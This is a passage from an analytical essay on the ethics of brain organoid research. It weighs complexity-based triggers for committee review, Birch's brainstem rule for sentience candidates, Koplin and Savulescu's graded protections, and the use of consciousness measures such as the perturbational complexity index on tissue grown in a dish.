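Supporters of the exemption can reply that requiring specialised review for every project would be worse. Hundreds of laboratories now grow brain organoids, and much of the work uses simple tissue to study disease. Committees would spend most of their time approving experiments that raise no new issue, and might pay less attention to the few that do. One working group at the Asilomar Conference warned that an oversight system could fail by being "too bureaucratic, onerous, or too broad". Researchers who see review as a pointless obstacle are also less likely to volunteer information.

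Delay can also harm patients. Brain diseases are the leading cause of ill health worldwide, according to the National Academies, and few have highly effective treatments. Jackson gives the example of Zika, a virus that can cause severe brain disorders in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy. Researchers infected organoids and saw the virus killing cells that would have produced neurons, an effect they had not seen in mice. They say that within two years they had found a drug to protect the baby. Patient advocates at the Asilomar Conference said they did not want research to slow down.

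The philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki, whose work Jackson discusses, describes two possible errors: allowing experiments on tissue that turns out to matter morally, and forbidding experiments on tissue that does not. He argues that people who call for caution, who often assume the first error is worse, need to justify that assumption. With today's organoids, the chance of harming the tissue is very small and the benefits to patients are real, so a ban would be hard to defend.

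The people closest to the research broadly agree that there is no emergency. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reported that researchers at the Asilomar meeting considered organoids and assembloids still too simple to require immediate action. Bernard Lo, who co-chaired the National Academies committee, took a similar position in *IRBs Facing Ethically Controversial Questions on Brain Research* (2021), an article for members of research review boards. He accepted that existing oversight was enough for now, but said that areas of no immediate concern could become concerning later and that people would need to re-examine them periodically.

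These are good reasons not to put every organoid through specialised review, but much weaker reasons not to keep track of the more complex ones. The ISSCR already has a category, 1B, for work that researchers report but committees do not normally review. If it moved long-lived organoids and large assembloids from Category 1A to 1B, researchers would have to send a short notice but would not have to wait for approval. The burden would be small, and the Asilomar report, which assumes that reporting is already the rule, calls this requirement insufficient.

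Reporting would not be enough by itself. A notice to one university's committee does not cover other laboratories' work, and it achieves little if nobody reads it. But reporting would give committees a chance to anticipate a change, which they do not have under the present rule.

The case for such a step has become stronger since 2021. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun was the lead author of the 2020 paper that the ISSCR cites in its warning about complex organoids. In an NPR broadcast carried by WVXU (2025), he recalled that people in the field had once preferred to see how the research progressed before recommending oversight. He said they had reached that point "rather quickly". His immediate worry was the welfare of animals with grafts, and he did not claim that organoids in a dish could suffer. Still, a committee that wanted reports on the more complex organoids would first have to tell researchers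 which ones qualified.

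## Complexity as a review trigger

A review trigger is a feature or measurement that moves a project to a stricter tier. The ISSCR and the National Academies both expected complexity to matter in this way, but neither explained how to measure it. Scientists might call an organoid "more complex" because it has more neurons, more cell types or more connected regions. They might also mean it is older, has more organised electrical activity, or exchanges signals with the outside world. Organoids often rank high on one of these properties and low on another. Researchers have linked organoids half a millimetre wide to a robot's sense of touch, while far larger ones receive no outside input. A committee's choice of measure would therefore largely decide which projects it reviewed.

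### Number of neurons

A neuron count looks like the easiest trigger to apply, because researchers can break an organoid into single cells, count a sample, and stain it for proteins that neurons make. But published figures vary widely. Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid* gives six to seven million neurons for a multi-region organoid from Johns Hopkins University, well above the Asilomar Conference figure of one to two million. Lavazza's *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* (2020) refers to tens of millions of cells.

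Some of the variation comes from whether people count all cells or only neurons. Brain tissue also contains glia, cells that support neurons. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019) found in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids* that glia made up about 40 per cent of the cells in their organoids after several months. A limit of two million would have to specify whether it applies to neurons or to all cells.

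The Asilomar report's comparison with honeybees shows why a committee cannot dismiss an organoid just because it has few neurons. But having as many neurons as a bee does not make an organoid as likely to feel something, because a bee's neurons form a complete brain that takes in signals from eyes and antennae and steers a body toward food and away from danger.

A complexity limit low enough to cover organoids would also cover the living cortex that surgeons sometimes remove from patients and laboratories study. A cubic centimetre of human cortex holds tens of millions of neurons. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tissue can be much larger and more mature than an organoid, and may have formed memories while it was part of a person. Yet people generally treat it as non-conscious and give it no moral status. Harris and colleagues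 conclude that worries about present organoids are premature at best.

This is a good argument against counting neurons, but it is less convincing as a reason not to worry about organoids. The usual treatment of removed cortex is a custom, and no existing test could confirm that it is right. Removed cortex is also cut off from the rest of the brain and usually survives for only days or weeks. An organoid can keep developing for years while researchers add the connections that removed cortex has lost. The comparison therefore suits a lone cortical organoid much better than an assembloid.

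### Cell types and brain regions

Researchers identify the cells in an organoid by using single-cell RNA sequencing to see which genes are active in each cell, then using software to group cells with similar gene activity. Trujillo and colleagues analysed 15,990 cells from organoids aged one, three, six and ten months. At one month, more than 70 per cent were progenitors, which divide to produce other cells. By three months, most were glia or excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire. Inhibitory neurons, which have the opposite effect, appeared mainly between six and ten months and reached about 15 per cent of all neurons.

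The Johns Hopkins organoid has about 80 per cent of the cell types found in an early fetal brain, as well as the beginnings of the barrier that separates blood from brain tissue. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that the organoid still lacks a complete network of blood vessels and long-range nerve fibres.

Counting regions would miss some progress. The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain’s regional layout* (2026) describes organoids made only of cortex in which gene activity varies from front to back, as it does in the fetal cortex during the second trimester. They are more brain-like than earlier cortical organoids, but a committee that counted regions would score both as one. More such advances are likely. According to The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026), the US government is promoting organoids as an alternative to animals in brain research,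 and scientists are working to overcome the organoids' main limitations.

The variety of cell types matters for sentience if feeling depends on a particular brain region, but scientists disagree about which one. Some would look first for a brainstem. A list of cell types also leaves out how the cells connect, which probably matters more.

### Connections between regions

Consciousness researchers are most interested in the connections between the thalamus and the cortex. The thalamus, deep in the brain, passes most sensory signals to the cortex and receives signals back. *Diencephalic organoids*, a review of work on this part of the brain, links these two-way connections to attention and arousal.

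Researchers have already rebuilt some of these connections by fusing thalamic and cortical organoids. Fibres from the thalamic organoids grew toward the areas where new cortical neurons settle, much as they do in a fetus, and the thalamic neurons began to fire in synchrony. A trigger based only on whether such connections exist would still be crude, because in a living brain they strengthen with age. *Recreating the human brain*, a review of assembloids, notes that scientists do not fully understand how they mature.

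The most elaborate example is the four-part assembloid that Kim, Imaizumi and colleagues (2025) described in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway*. Goldman (2025) reports in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish* that each of the four organoids was about 2.5 millimetres wide and had close to a million cells. The researchers lined up the organoids in order, and after about 100 days the organoids had fused into a chain a centimetre long.

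Kim and colleagues checked the connections by tracing them with a rabies virus, which spreads between connected neurons, and by watching the cells with calcium imaging, which makes active neurons light up. Waves of activity started in the sensory part and travelled through the spinal and thalamic parts to the cortex. Adding capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, set off waves immediately.

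The team also altered Nav1.7, a protein that sensory neurons use to fire. People with some mutations in it are extremely sensitive to pain, while people with other mutations feel none. A mutation linked to extreme sensitivity made the waves more frequent. When the team disabled the protein, the sensory neurons still responded to a painful chemical, but the rest of the chain no longer fired in step with them.

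The assembloid thus reproduces some of what distinguishes people who feel too much pain from people who feel none. Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, says that it feels no pain because other brain centres have to process the signals before they become unpleasant. In The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, the pain researcher Kirsty Bannister similarly noted that the assembloid lacks the descending pathway, through which the brain adjusts pain signals in the spinal cord. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on missing parts that a later experiment could add.

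A trigger based on the thalamus would be useless for bees, which have neither a thalamus nor a cortex. This is a smaller problem for organoids, because tissue grown from human cells follows the human plan of development, so if it ever felt anything, it would probably do so in roughly the way human brains do.

### Age in culture

Age is the easiest property to check, since a laboratory only needs to record when it started the culture. Tangermann (2026) reports in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* that researchers kept organoids for five years to study how they age. Cottier writes in *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* that the tissue seems to age much as real brains do.

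However, age is a good guide to maturity only if organoids develop at a similar pace. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* describes some that start firing after weeks and others that take months. Pașca's laboratory is also trying to speed up the development of its assembloids so that they resemble adult tissue. If it succeeds, a six-month-old assembloid could be more mature than today's two-year-old organoids, and a trigger based on age would fail to flag it for review.

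### Patterned electrical activity

The best-known evidence of organised activity in organoids comes from a 2019 study by Trujillo and colleagues, who placed cortical organoids in eight wells, each with 64 electrodes, and recorded from them weekly for ten months. At two months the tissue was mostly silent, with a burst of firing about every 20 seconds. By six months, each burst contained smaller waves that repeated two or three times a second.

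The bursts then became less regular. The team measured this with the coefficient of variation of the time between them:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

A value near 0 means that bursts come at regular intervals, and a value near 1 means that their timing looks random. The value rose from about 0 at two months to about 1 at ten months. To test what caused the patterns, the team used drugs to block excitatory signals, which stopped the bursts. A drug that blocked inhibitory signals left the bursts but removed the faster waves inside them, so the waves depended on both kinds of connection.

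The brain activity of premature babies also alternates between strong bursts and relative quiet, as Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026) describe in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability*. Trujillo and colleagues wanted to know whether the organoids' activity changed with age in the same way. They obtained 567 data points from scalp recordings of 39 premature babies. Of the 23 measurements included, such as the number of bursts per hour, they kept the 12 they thought they could fairly compare with recordings taken directly from tissue.

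They trained a statistical model to predict a baby's age from those measurements, then applied it unchanged to the organoid recordings. The model worked on babies whose data was not used in training. It predicted age poorly for organoids younger than 25 weeks, but its average prediction for older ones followed their true age, although individual predictions varied a lot. There was no such trend for mouse neurons, flat layers of human neurons, or cultured cells from human fetal brains.

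The result is easy to overstate. Lavazza wrote that the software "found no significant differences" between the babies' patterns and the organoids', though he added that the two kinds of brain are not the same. But the model's task was to estimate age, not to tell babies from organoids. A model that predicts children's ages from their heights would also put saplings roughly in order of age, but that would not mean saplings are like children. The model's failure on other cultures makes a coincidence less likely. Still, the team left out almost half of the measurements, and some of those it kept, such as the typical length of a burst, changed differently in the two groups. Trujillo and colleagues say they "do not claim functional equivalence" between organoids and a full cortex.

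Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of sentience, because bursts separated by silence also occur in adults under deep anaesthesia. Stronger synchrony is no better evidence, because it can indicate a seizure. People briefly lose awareness during an absence seizure, and *Diencephalic organoids* describes a thalamus–cortex assembloid in which a gene variant linked to such seizures made both parts fire in excessive synchrony. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, a 2026 review, sensibly advises readers to treat organoid activity as immature and simplified.

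### Sensory input and motor output

In the Braille experiment, a machine-learning program classified letters from an organoid's nerve impulses, though at first the organoid itself seems to be reading by touch. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, slid a robotic touch sensor over each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 samples. They divided each recording into eight areas, each of which set the pulses for one of eight electrodes. They then counted the organoid's nerve impulses at each electrode for half a second and gave the eight counts to the program.

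The program averaged 61 per cent accuracy with one organoid, which looks impressive given that random guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time. With three organoids on the same device, it scored 59, 62 and 67 per cent using each separately, and 83 per cent using all 24 counts together.

The team also ran the program on the electrical pulses without an organoid, and it was right 82 per cent of the time, so the pulses already contained the information needed to identify the letters. A single organoid lost some of that information, and three together preserved roughly all of it. The organoids did help when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the data, keeping accuracy between 68 and 83 per cent, compared with 55 to 67 per cent without them. That might be useful in engineering, but it does not show that the tissue recognised anything. The organoids received no feedback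 about whether an answer was right, so they had no opportunity to learn the task.

Researchers have also given organoids a simple output. *Human neuromuscular junction three-dimensional organoid models and the insight in motor disorders* describes an experiment in which a team placed human spinal cord organoids beside limb buds from mouse embryos. The limb buds contracted for at least two weeks, which they did not do alone. They stopped when the team added curare, a poison that blocks signals from nerve to muscle.

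Input and output matter for sentience if feelings exist to help an animal decide what to do. One participant at the Asilomar Conference argued that nervous systems evolved to represent the world in ways that support useful behaviour. On this view, the important feature is a closed loop, in which the tissue's own activity changes the signals it receives next. The Braille organoids had no such loop, but the flat culture that learned to play *Pong* did. Learning may soon be common in larger tissue too. Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* that three connected organoids learned something that others could not.

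### The Asilomar proposals

Participants at the Asilomar Conference suggested four ways to watch for sentience without waiting for proof of it:

- compare organoids with simple animals that show evident sentience
- track particular capabilities, such as sustained oscillations, responses to stimuli, and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state
- develop better theories of how the organisation of neurons relates to morally important capacities
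- define combinations of "size, complexity, and/or function" that would make ethical review mandatory

Comparing organoids with animals would help most if it covered organisation as well as size. This would still be difficult, because an organoid in a dish has almost no behaviour to compare. Tracking capabilities is easier, but organoids already oscillate and respond to stimuli, so a committee that treated either as a trigger for review would have to review a great deal of ordinary research. These capabilities are more useful as a record of how the field is changing.

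The proposal for combined triggers is the most practical, but the conference report gives no numerical thresholds, leaving them to be set through academic discussion and refined over time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics suggests also considering the tissue's surroundings, such as a link to a computer, and the purpose of the research, such as reproducing responses to pain. Harris and colleagues think the debate about organoid consciousness gets too much attention, but even they see value in specifying early warning signs.

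### A combined trigger at work

Suppose a committee required specialised review for any tissue that met at least two of these conditions:

- **Size:** it has more than a million neurons, roughly as many as a honeybee.
- **Connection:** it has working connections among three or more regions of the nervous system, or between thalamus and cortex.
- **Function:** it is part of a closed loop with a body, a computer or some other environment.

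The table shows how this invented rule applies to the cases above. It includes the bee only as a check, because a sensible rule should cover that case.

| Case | Size | Connection | Function | Specialised review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cortical organoid | Yes | No | No | No |
| Johns Hopkins multi-region organoid | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Four-part sensory assembloid | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
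| Braille organoids | No | No | No | No |
| Flat culture that played *Pong* | No | No | Yes | No |
| Removed human cortex (1 cm³) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Honeybee | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule requires review of the bee, whether or not the bee passes the size test, but not of removed cortex. A simple count gets both cases wrong. If meeting one condition were enough to trigger review, the committee would have to review everything in the table except the Braille organoids. If all three were required, it would review none of the laboratory tissue.

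Requiring two still produces some false alarms. The sensory assembloid probably feels nothing, yet it would need full review. So would many thalamus–cortex assembloids that researchers use to study epilepsy, if they were large enough. The extra review seems acceptable for a new kind of assembloid, but repeating all of it for every laboratory that used an established kind would be wasteful.

The cases the rule misses are more worrying. The *Pong* culture does not trigger review because it is small and has only one region, although it has a closed loop, which some scientists consider the most important condition. The Johns Hopkins organoid's status depends on whether its regions have working connections, so a laboratory could also avoid review by not looking for them. The committee could prevent this by assuming that regions grown or joined together are connected unless the researchers show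 otherwise.

The rule would also miss some of the most important changes to tissue that had already triggered a review. If researchers added the missing descending pathway to the sensory assembloid, the assembloid would gain one of the parts that experts cite as missing when they say it cannot feel pain, but its score would still be two out of three. A committee would therefore need to review an approved project again whenever researchers added a region or closed a loop.

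## Sentience candidates and precautionary thresholds

A committee can check an organoid's size, its connections and its links to the outside world, but only as proxies for whether the tissue might feel something. Philosophers have therefore tried to say how much evidence of feeling is enough for researchers to owe the tissue some protection, and what that protection should be.

### What a sentience candidate is

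Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, proposes a category for beings whose sentience is uncertain. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making decisions that affect the system.
- It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

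Rats are sentient by general agreement. Bees are sentience candidates, because some credible theories imply that they have feelings and others imply that they do not. A patient whose brainstem has permanently stopped working is not a candidate, since no credible theory implies that they feel anything. That agreement is why the law lets doctors take organs from brain-dead donors.

Brain tissue does not become a sentience candidate just by being complex. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about 69 billion neurons, while the cortex has only 16 billion. Yet people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally, and there is no evidence that the cerebellum produces conscious experience. An organoid that modelled only the cerebellum would therefore not become a candidate by growing larger.

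The word "irresponsible" makes candidature partly a value judgement, as Birch acknowledges. Two people could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is safe to ignore. At first, candidature only requires decision-makers to consider which precautions would be proportionate to the risk, and to reach a decision instead of leaving the matter open indefinitely. They do not have to treat the candidate as certainly sentient.

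### Which theories count as reasonable

A possibility is realistic only if at least one reasonable, evidence-based theory supports it. Birch identifies five such positions on what sentience requires.

| Position | What sentience requires | Animals that could be sentient |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Brain mechanisms found only in primates | Primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms found only in the mammalian cortex | Mammals |
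| R3 | The cortex in mammals, or something that does a similar job in other animals | Mammals, birds and perhaps others |
| R4 | The midbrain and other structures below the cortex | Vertebrates |
| R5 | The same structures as R4, or something that does a similar job in other animals | Vertebrates, insects and perhaps others |

He thinks scientists can agree that all five of these deserve to be taken seriously and that views outside the range do not, though he does not expect them to agree on one. The range excludes the view that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. It also excludes the idea that a spinal cord could feel something by itself.

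The midbrain positions, R4 and R5, matter most for organoids. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports a new argument for them. When researchers stimulate the cortex, people may notice a light or a noise but hardly ever feel pain. Two neuroscientists take this as a sign that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem. The observation is suggestive, but pain may instead depend on several areas of cortex acting together, in which case stimulating one small patch would not produce it.

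### The brainstem rule

The brainstem joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord, and the midbrain is its upper part. Birch's brainstem rule covers any neural organoid that develops a functioning brainstem, or grows nerve fibres into one. If that brainstem regulates arousal and leads to sleep–wake cycles, the organoid is a sentience candidate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Several theories of what sentience requires are reasonable, and present evidence does not settle which is right.
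2. On some of them, a working midbrain and the structures around it are enough for a minimal form of sentience, even without a cortex.
3. An organoid whose brainstem regulates arousal and produces sleep–wake cycles would plausibly have what those theories require.
4. At least one reasonable theory therefore implies that the organoid is probably sentient.
5. It would be irresponsible to ignore a possibility with that much support.
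6. The organoid is therefore a sentience candidate, however small it is.

A scientist who believes that sentience requires a cortex can accept every step of the argument, because it assumes only that the midbrain theories might be right. Suppose a reviewer gives those theories a one-in-five chance of being right, and thinks that if they are, a particular organoid is as likely as not to be sentient. These invented numbers imply a chance of sentience of at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 per cent, and people routinely take precautions against smaller risks.

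The rival camps also agree that a human being cannot be sentient without a functioning brainstem, though they disagree about why. Midbrain theorists think the brainstem helps to generate experience. Cortex theorists usually compare it to a computer's power cable, which allows a program to run but does not run the program itself. This agreement is a good reason to doubt that an organoid without a brainstem is sentient. It supports the rule less than it seems to, however, because on the cortex theorists' view a brainstem grown without a cortex would not be sentient either. They can accept the rule only because they might be wrong about the cortex.

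Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because the midbrain theories describe brainstems that control living bodies. Birch accepts that people should start out sceptical about sentient tissue. But he argues that if a brainstem kept working after the rest of the body was gone, nobody would be entitled to be confident that feeling had stopped. An organoid with a working brainstem would be a similar system, except that scientists would have built it from cells.

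### What counts as a functioning brainstem

Laboratories already grow organoids that model the midbrain, and the multi-region organoid from Johns Hopkins University includes midbrain and hindbrain tissue. Under the rule, besides containing the right cells, the tissue would have to control how active the rest of the organoid was and switch it between states resembling sleep and waking.

An organoid could acquire a brainstem in several ways. It might grow one unprompted, much as one cortical organoid grew the beginnings of eyes. It might send fibres into a brainstem taken from an animal. In a similar experiment, an organoid connected to a mouse's spinal cord and made nearby muscle contract. An artificial device that regulated the tissue as a brainstem does would also count as one.

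The rule does not specify how regular the cycles must be or how long they must last, so a committee would have to decide. Organoids alternate between bursts and silences every few seconds, which is clearly too fast to be sleep and waking. A reasonable test would be to look for distinct patterns of electrical activity that each last for minutes or hours, then check whether they stop alternating when researchers silence the brainstem tissue.

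### Ban the research or review it

Birch offers two responses once an organoid is a sentience candidate. One is to ban the creation of that type of organoid, for a fixed time or indefinitely. He does not regard this as drastic, because researchers could still use simpler brain organoids and organoids of other organs. The other is to allow the research under rules modelled on those for animal experiments. In Britain, scientists would need a licence and the approval of an ethics board, which would weigh the likely harm against the benefits and ask whether an organoid without a brainstem would do instead.

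The main argument for the second option is consistency. Society allows painful experiments on rats, which are clearly sentient. If it banned experiments on tissue that might be sentient, scientists might use more rats.

Brain tissue in a dish might be able to suffer even though it has no body to injure. People who have lost a limb can still feel pain in the missing limb, so the brain can produce pain without any signal from the body part that seems to hurt. An organoid with similar pathways might activate them unpredictably. The same could be true of pathways for hunger, thirst or cold.

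Birch leaves the choice between the two responses to public debate and says that different organoids might call for different responses. For the first organoids with working brainstems, a temporary ban seems the better choice. Animal review relies on visible signs of distress, which tissue in a dish does not show, so a committee could not weigh the harms properly until someone found another way to recognise suffering.

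### A large cortical organoid with no brainstem

A cortical organoid might have two million neurons, spend two years in a dish and produce complex electrical waves. If it had no brainstem and no device that acts as one, the brainstem rule would not make it a candidate. It could still qualify under another theory, because the rule describes only one way of becoming a candidate.

Birch gives other reasons to think that such an organoid is not a sentience candidate. It has no midbrain, so midbrain theories give no grounds for thinking it sentient. Cortex theories give more reason to consider the possibility, but the organoid lacks the brainstem arousal system that supports cortical activity, and Birch knows of no organoid that shows sleep–wake cycles. The organoid also has no active blood flow.

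Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by disconnecting much of one side of the cortex from the rest of the brain while leaving its blood supply intact. In 2025 a team that included the neuroscientist Marcello Massimini reported that the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, even while the patient was awake. This tissue is far more mature than any organoid, yet it seems unable to produce waking activity on its own. Slow waves do not prove that experience is absent, since people sometimes dream during deep sleep, but the finding is a good reason not to worry much about a lone cortical organoid.

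However, if the brainstem's only role in sentience is to keep the cortex active, drugs or electrical pulses might be able to replace it. A researcher who used them to keep a cortical organoid in a waking pattern of activity might make it a sentience candidate without adding any cells. A committee should therefore ask what researchers plan to do to an organoid as well as what it contains.

### Koplin and Savulescu's graded framework

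In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) propose three levels of protection. They would apply only the ordinary rules for stem cells and human tissue to organoids without phenomenal consciousness, because an organoid that experiences nothing cannot suffer.

Nobody can detect consciousness in an organoid, so Koplin and Savulescu estimate when it begins in a fetus. Some researchers think a fetus becomes conscious at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and can feel pain at about 30. Koplin and Savulescu think these estimates are uncertain enough that sentience might begin at 20 weeks, so they would treat an organoid as potentially conscious once it resembled the brain of a 20-week fetus.

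They do not think research should stop there. Many people believe it is always wrong to harm a person without consent, but personhood usually requires abilities such as reasoning or self-awareness, which a merely conscious organoid would probably lack. They point out that society already allows experiments on conscious animals, and adapt principles from animal ethics. Research on a potentially conscious organoid could go ahead if:

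- the expected benefits were great enough to justify the harm
- tissue that could not feel anything would not serve the purpose
- researchers used as few organoids as possible
- the organoids had no more capacity for suffering than the research required
- researchers kept any suffering to a minimum, for example by using an anaesthetic
- the organoids did not suffer severely for a long time, unless the scientific goal was critically important

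The third level covers organoids that might develop higher mental abilities, such as mature ones that interact with the outside world. Researchers would have to screen for any abilities the organoids could plausibly have, err on the side of overestimating those abilities, and meet the needs that came with them, which might include stimulation or even company. They could not make the organoids more mentally sophisticated than the research required, and they would need a stronger justification for the work. Killing an organoid could also become a harm in itself, even if it died painlessly, because a being that knows it exists can have hopes for the future.

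These levels are based on the assumption that a being's mental abilities indicate what it is owed. Kreitmair (2023), in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, argues that what scientists can learn about an organoid's consciousness will not be enough to determine which protections it should have. This is a serious problem for the third level, where a committee would have to compare the interests of beings with very unfamiliar minds. It is less serious for the second, because most of its precautions make sense for anything that might suffer.

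### Where the two schemes draw their lines

The brainstem rule depends on a particular part of the brain and what it does, while the 20-week line depends on overall maturity, so the same tissue can meet one threshold but not the other.

| Tissue | Brainstem rule | Koplin and Savulescu |
|---|---|---|
| Cortical organoid resembling a 10-week fetal brain | Does not apply | Ordinary tissue rules |
| Mature cortical organoid resembling fetal cortex after 20 weeks, with no brainstem | Does not apply | Potentially conscious |
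| Small, immature organoid with a working brainstem and sleep–wake cycles | Sentience candidate | Unclear |
| Mature organoid with a working brainstem that interacts with the outside world | Sentience candidate | Might have higher abilities |

The second row may already describe real organoids. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gene activity of some organoids resembles that of a fetal brain at up to 24 weeks. By that measure, these organoids would have crossed the 20-week line. But Koplin and Savulescu refer to physical structure, and no organoid has anything like the structure of a whole fetal brain. A committee that adopted the 20-week line would first have to specify which kind of resemblance counted.

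The line also leaves some margin for error. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025) reviews the fetal evidence and concludes that consciousness is unlikely before week 24. Fibres from the thalamus reach the cortex at roughly that time, but the two regions become much better coordinated only at 29 to 31 weeks. The paper also gives a reason to keep the margin, which is that doctors once mistakenly believed that newborn babies could not feel pain.

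The brainstem rule is easier to apply to organoids than Koplin and Savulescu's age-based threshold, because organoids often develop unevenly. Assigning tissue a developmental age in weeks makes sense if all its parts mature together, as they roughly do in a fetus. An assembloid may combine parts at different stages, and it may never acquire a brainstem. The strength of Koplin and Savulescu's scheme is its detailed account of researchers' duties, which a committee could attach to the brainstem rule.

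### Measuring complexity with a pulse

A consciousness marker is a measurable sign that scientists take as evidence of consciousness. Most existing markers do not work on tissue in a dish. For example, doctors may ask an unresponsive patient to imagine something and look for the matching brain activity, or play a series of sounds and measure how the brain reacts to an unexpected one. An organoid cannot understand the request or hear the sounds.

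The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Massimini and his colleagues developed, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the senses. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the response with electrodes on the scalp. They repeat this many times and average the results to remove activity that the pulse did not cause. Then they make a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment, and enter a 1 wherever the response was statistically significant and a 0 everywhere else. Finally, they measure how far a computer can compress the table:

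PCI = (c × log₂ L) ÷ (L × H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns the compression program finds, and L is the number of entries in the table. H measures how evenly the table is divided between 1s and 0s, and equals 1 when there are equal numbers of each. The overall score is near 0 for a very repetitive table and about 1 for a random one.

In deep sleep, the pulse usually sets off a simple wave that stays in one place or looks much the same wherever it spreads, so the table compresses well. In someone who is awake, regions respond differently as the signal travels between them, so the table is harder to compress. A high score therefore suggests that the cortex is connected and that its regions respond in varied ways.

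The usual cut-off for the perturbational complexity index is 0.31. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set it in 2016 using 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. The cut-off separated conscious from unconscious cases without error. The team then tested patients with severe brain injuries. Of 38 who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off. So did 9 of 43 who showed no such signs, which suggests that some of them may have been conscious but unable to show it.

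Applying 0.31 to an organoid would be a mistake because the value depends partly on the equipment. A magnetic coil made for a human head is far too large for tissue a few millimetres wide, so researchers would have to use electrodes instead, and changing the number or spacing of electrodes could change the score.

A more basic problem is that the cut-off was set using people who could report their experiences. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) points out that organoids differ so much from people that the same score might not mean the same thing. The index was designed to tell whether a human brain, which is certainly capable of consciousness, is conscious at a given moment. It cannot show whether a new kind of tissue has that capacity, so an organoid might score 0.4 without feeling anything, or feel something despite scoring 0.2.

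The index could still be useful for comparisons. If its score for an organoid rose sharply after researchers added a new region, a committee would have a reason to review the organoid again, even without knowing what score would indicate consciousness.

### Melloni's proposal

On 11 November 2026, the neuroscientists Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France published in *Neuron* an experimental framework for investigating whether organoids could be intelligent or conscious. It is the most recent attempt to develop a test specifically for organoids. According to *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (Weiler, 2026), Melloni does not think that present organoids are conscious, but she finds it conceivable that future ones will be and thinks scientists should work out now how to test for it. She and other colleagues also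 want an international body to regulate organoid research.

Starting early is sensible, but any test has to overcome the problem that limits the PCI. Scientists can learn how often a test is wrong only by trying it on cases where they already know the answer, and they have no organoid that everyone agrees is conscious.

A test built on a particular theory of consciousness also depends on that theory being right. Dehaene is a leading supporter of the global workspace theory, which holds that a brain becomes conscious of information by broadcasting it widely. Melloni helped run a large experiment comparing that theory with a rival, integrated information theory. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some of the main predictions of both. A test result would be more convincing if it meant the same thing under several theories than if it depended on one.

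Testing also raises an ethical dilemma, which McKeown (2023) describes in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*. To learn how to recognise a conscious organoid, scientists might have to make one, which is what they were trying to avoid. But if they never learn, they might make conscious organoids without realising it. Working up gradually from simple tissue and stopping at the first ambiguous result would both reduce this risk.

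### The case against organoid consciousness

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think the concern is misplaced, at least for organoids without a body. Croxford and Bayne accept that precaution does not require proof. Society already takes precautions for babies, many animals and some patients with brain damage. But they think it does require a "reasonable suspicion" of consciousness, based on assumptions that experts broadly share. Being unable to rule out consciousness is not enough, since some theories don't rule it out even in plants.

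They look for constraints that many theories of consciousness share rather than relying on any one theory, because a recent review counted 22 of them. One constraint is that consciousness depends on having a body and living in an environment. Another is that conscious states represent something, as seeing a red apple represents the apple as red. On many accounts, brain activity represents an apple because of its links to real apples or its role in guiding the hand that reaches for one. A disembodied organoid has no such links, so it is hard to see what its activity could represent.

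Wood and colleagues think scientists are too quick to dismiss organoid consciousness. They answer the objection that organoids lack bodies by pointing to dreams and phantom limbs, in which people have vivid experiences that current sensation does not explain. These examples show that a brain can be conscious without much input at the time, but not that it could become conscious without ever having had any, because the dreamer's brain has spent years connected to a body.

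Wood and colleagues argue mainly from development. Heart organoids start to beat on their own when they are mature enough. Brain organoids are made of human cells that follow the same genetic programme as a developing brain, and consciousness is one result of that programme. Scientists value organoids because they copy human brain development, so Wood and colleagues ask why consciousness should be the one function that never appears. They conclude that sceptics should have to justify their confidence.

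The comparison with the heart can also support the sceptics. A small piece of heart tissue can beat, but it cannot pump blood, because that takes chambers, valves and vessels. Consciousness might be like beating, in which case a maturing organoid might develop it without help, or like pumping, in which case it depends on an organised system that cells in a dish do not build. Nobody knows which comparison is better, so the heart analogy cannot justify putting the whole burden of proof on the sceptics, but it does give them reason not to rule out consciousness in future organoids simply because present ones lack it.

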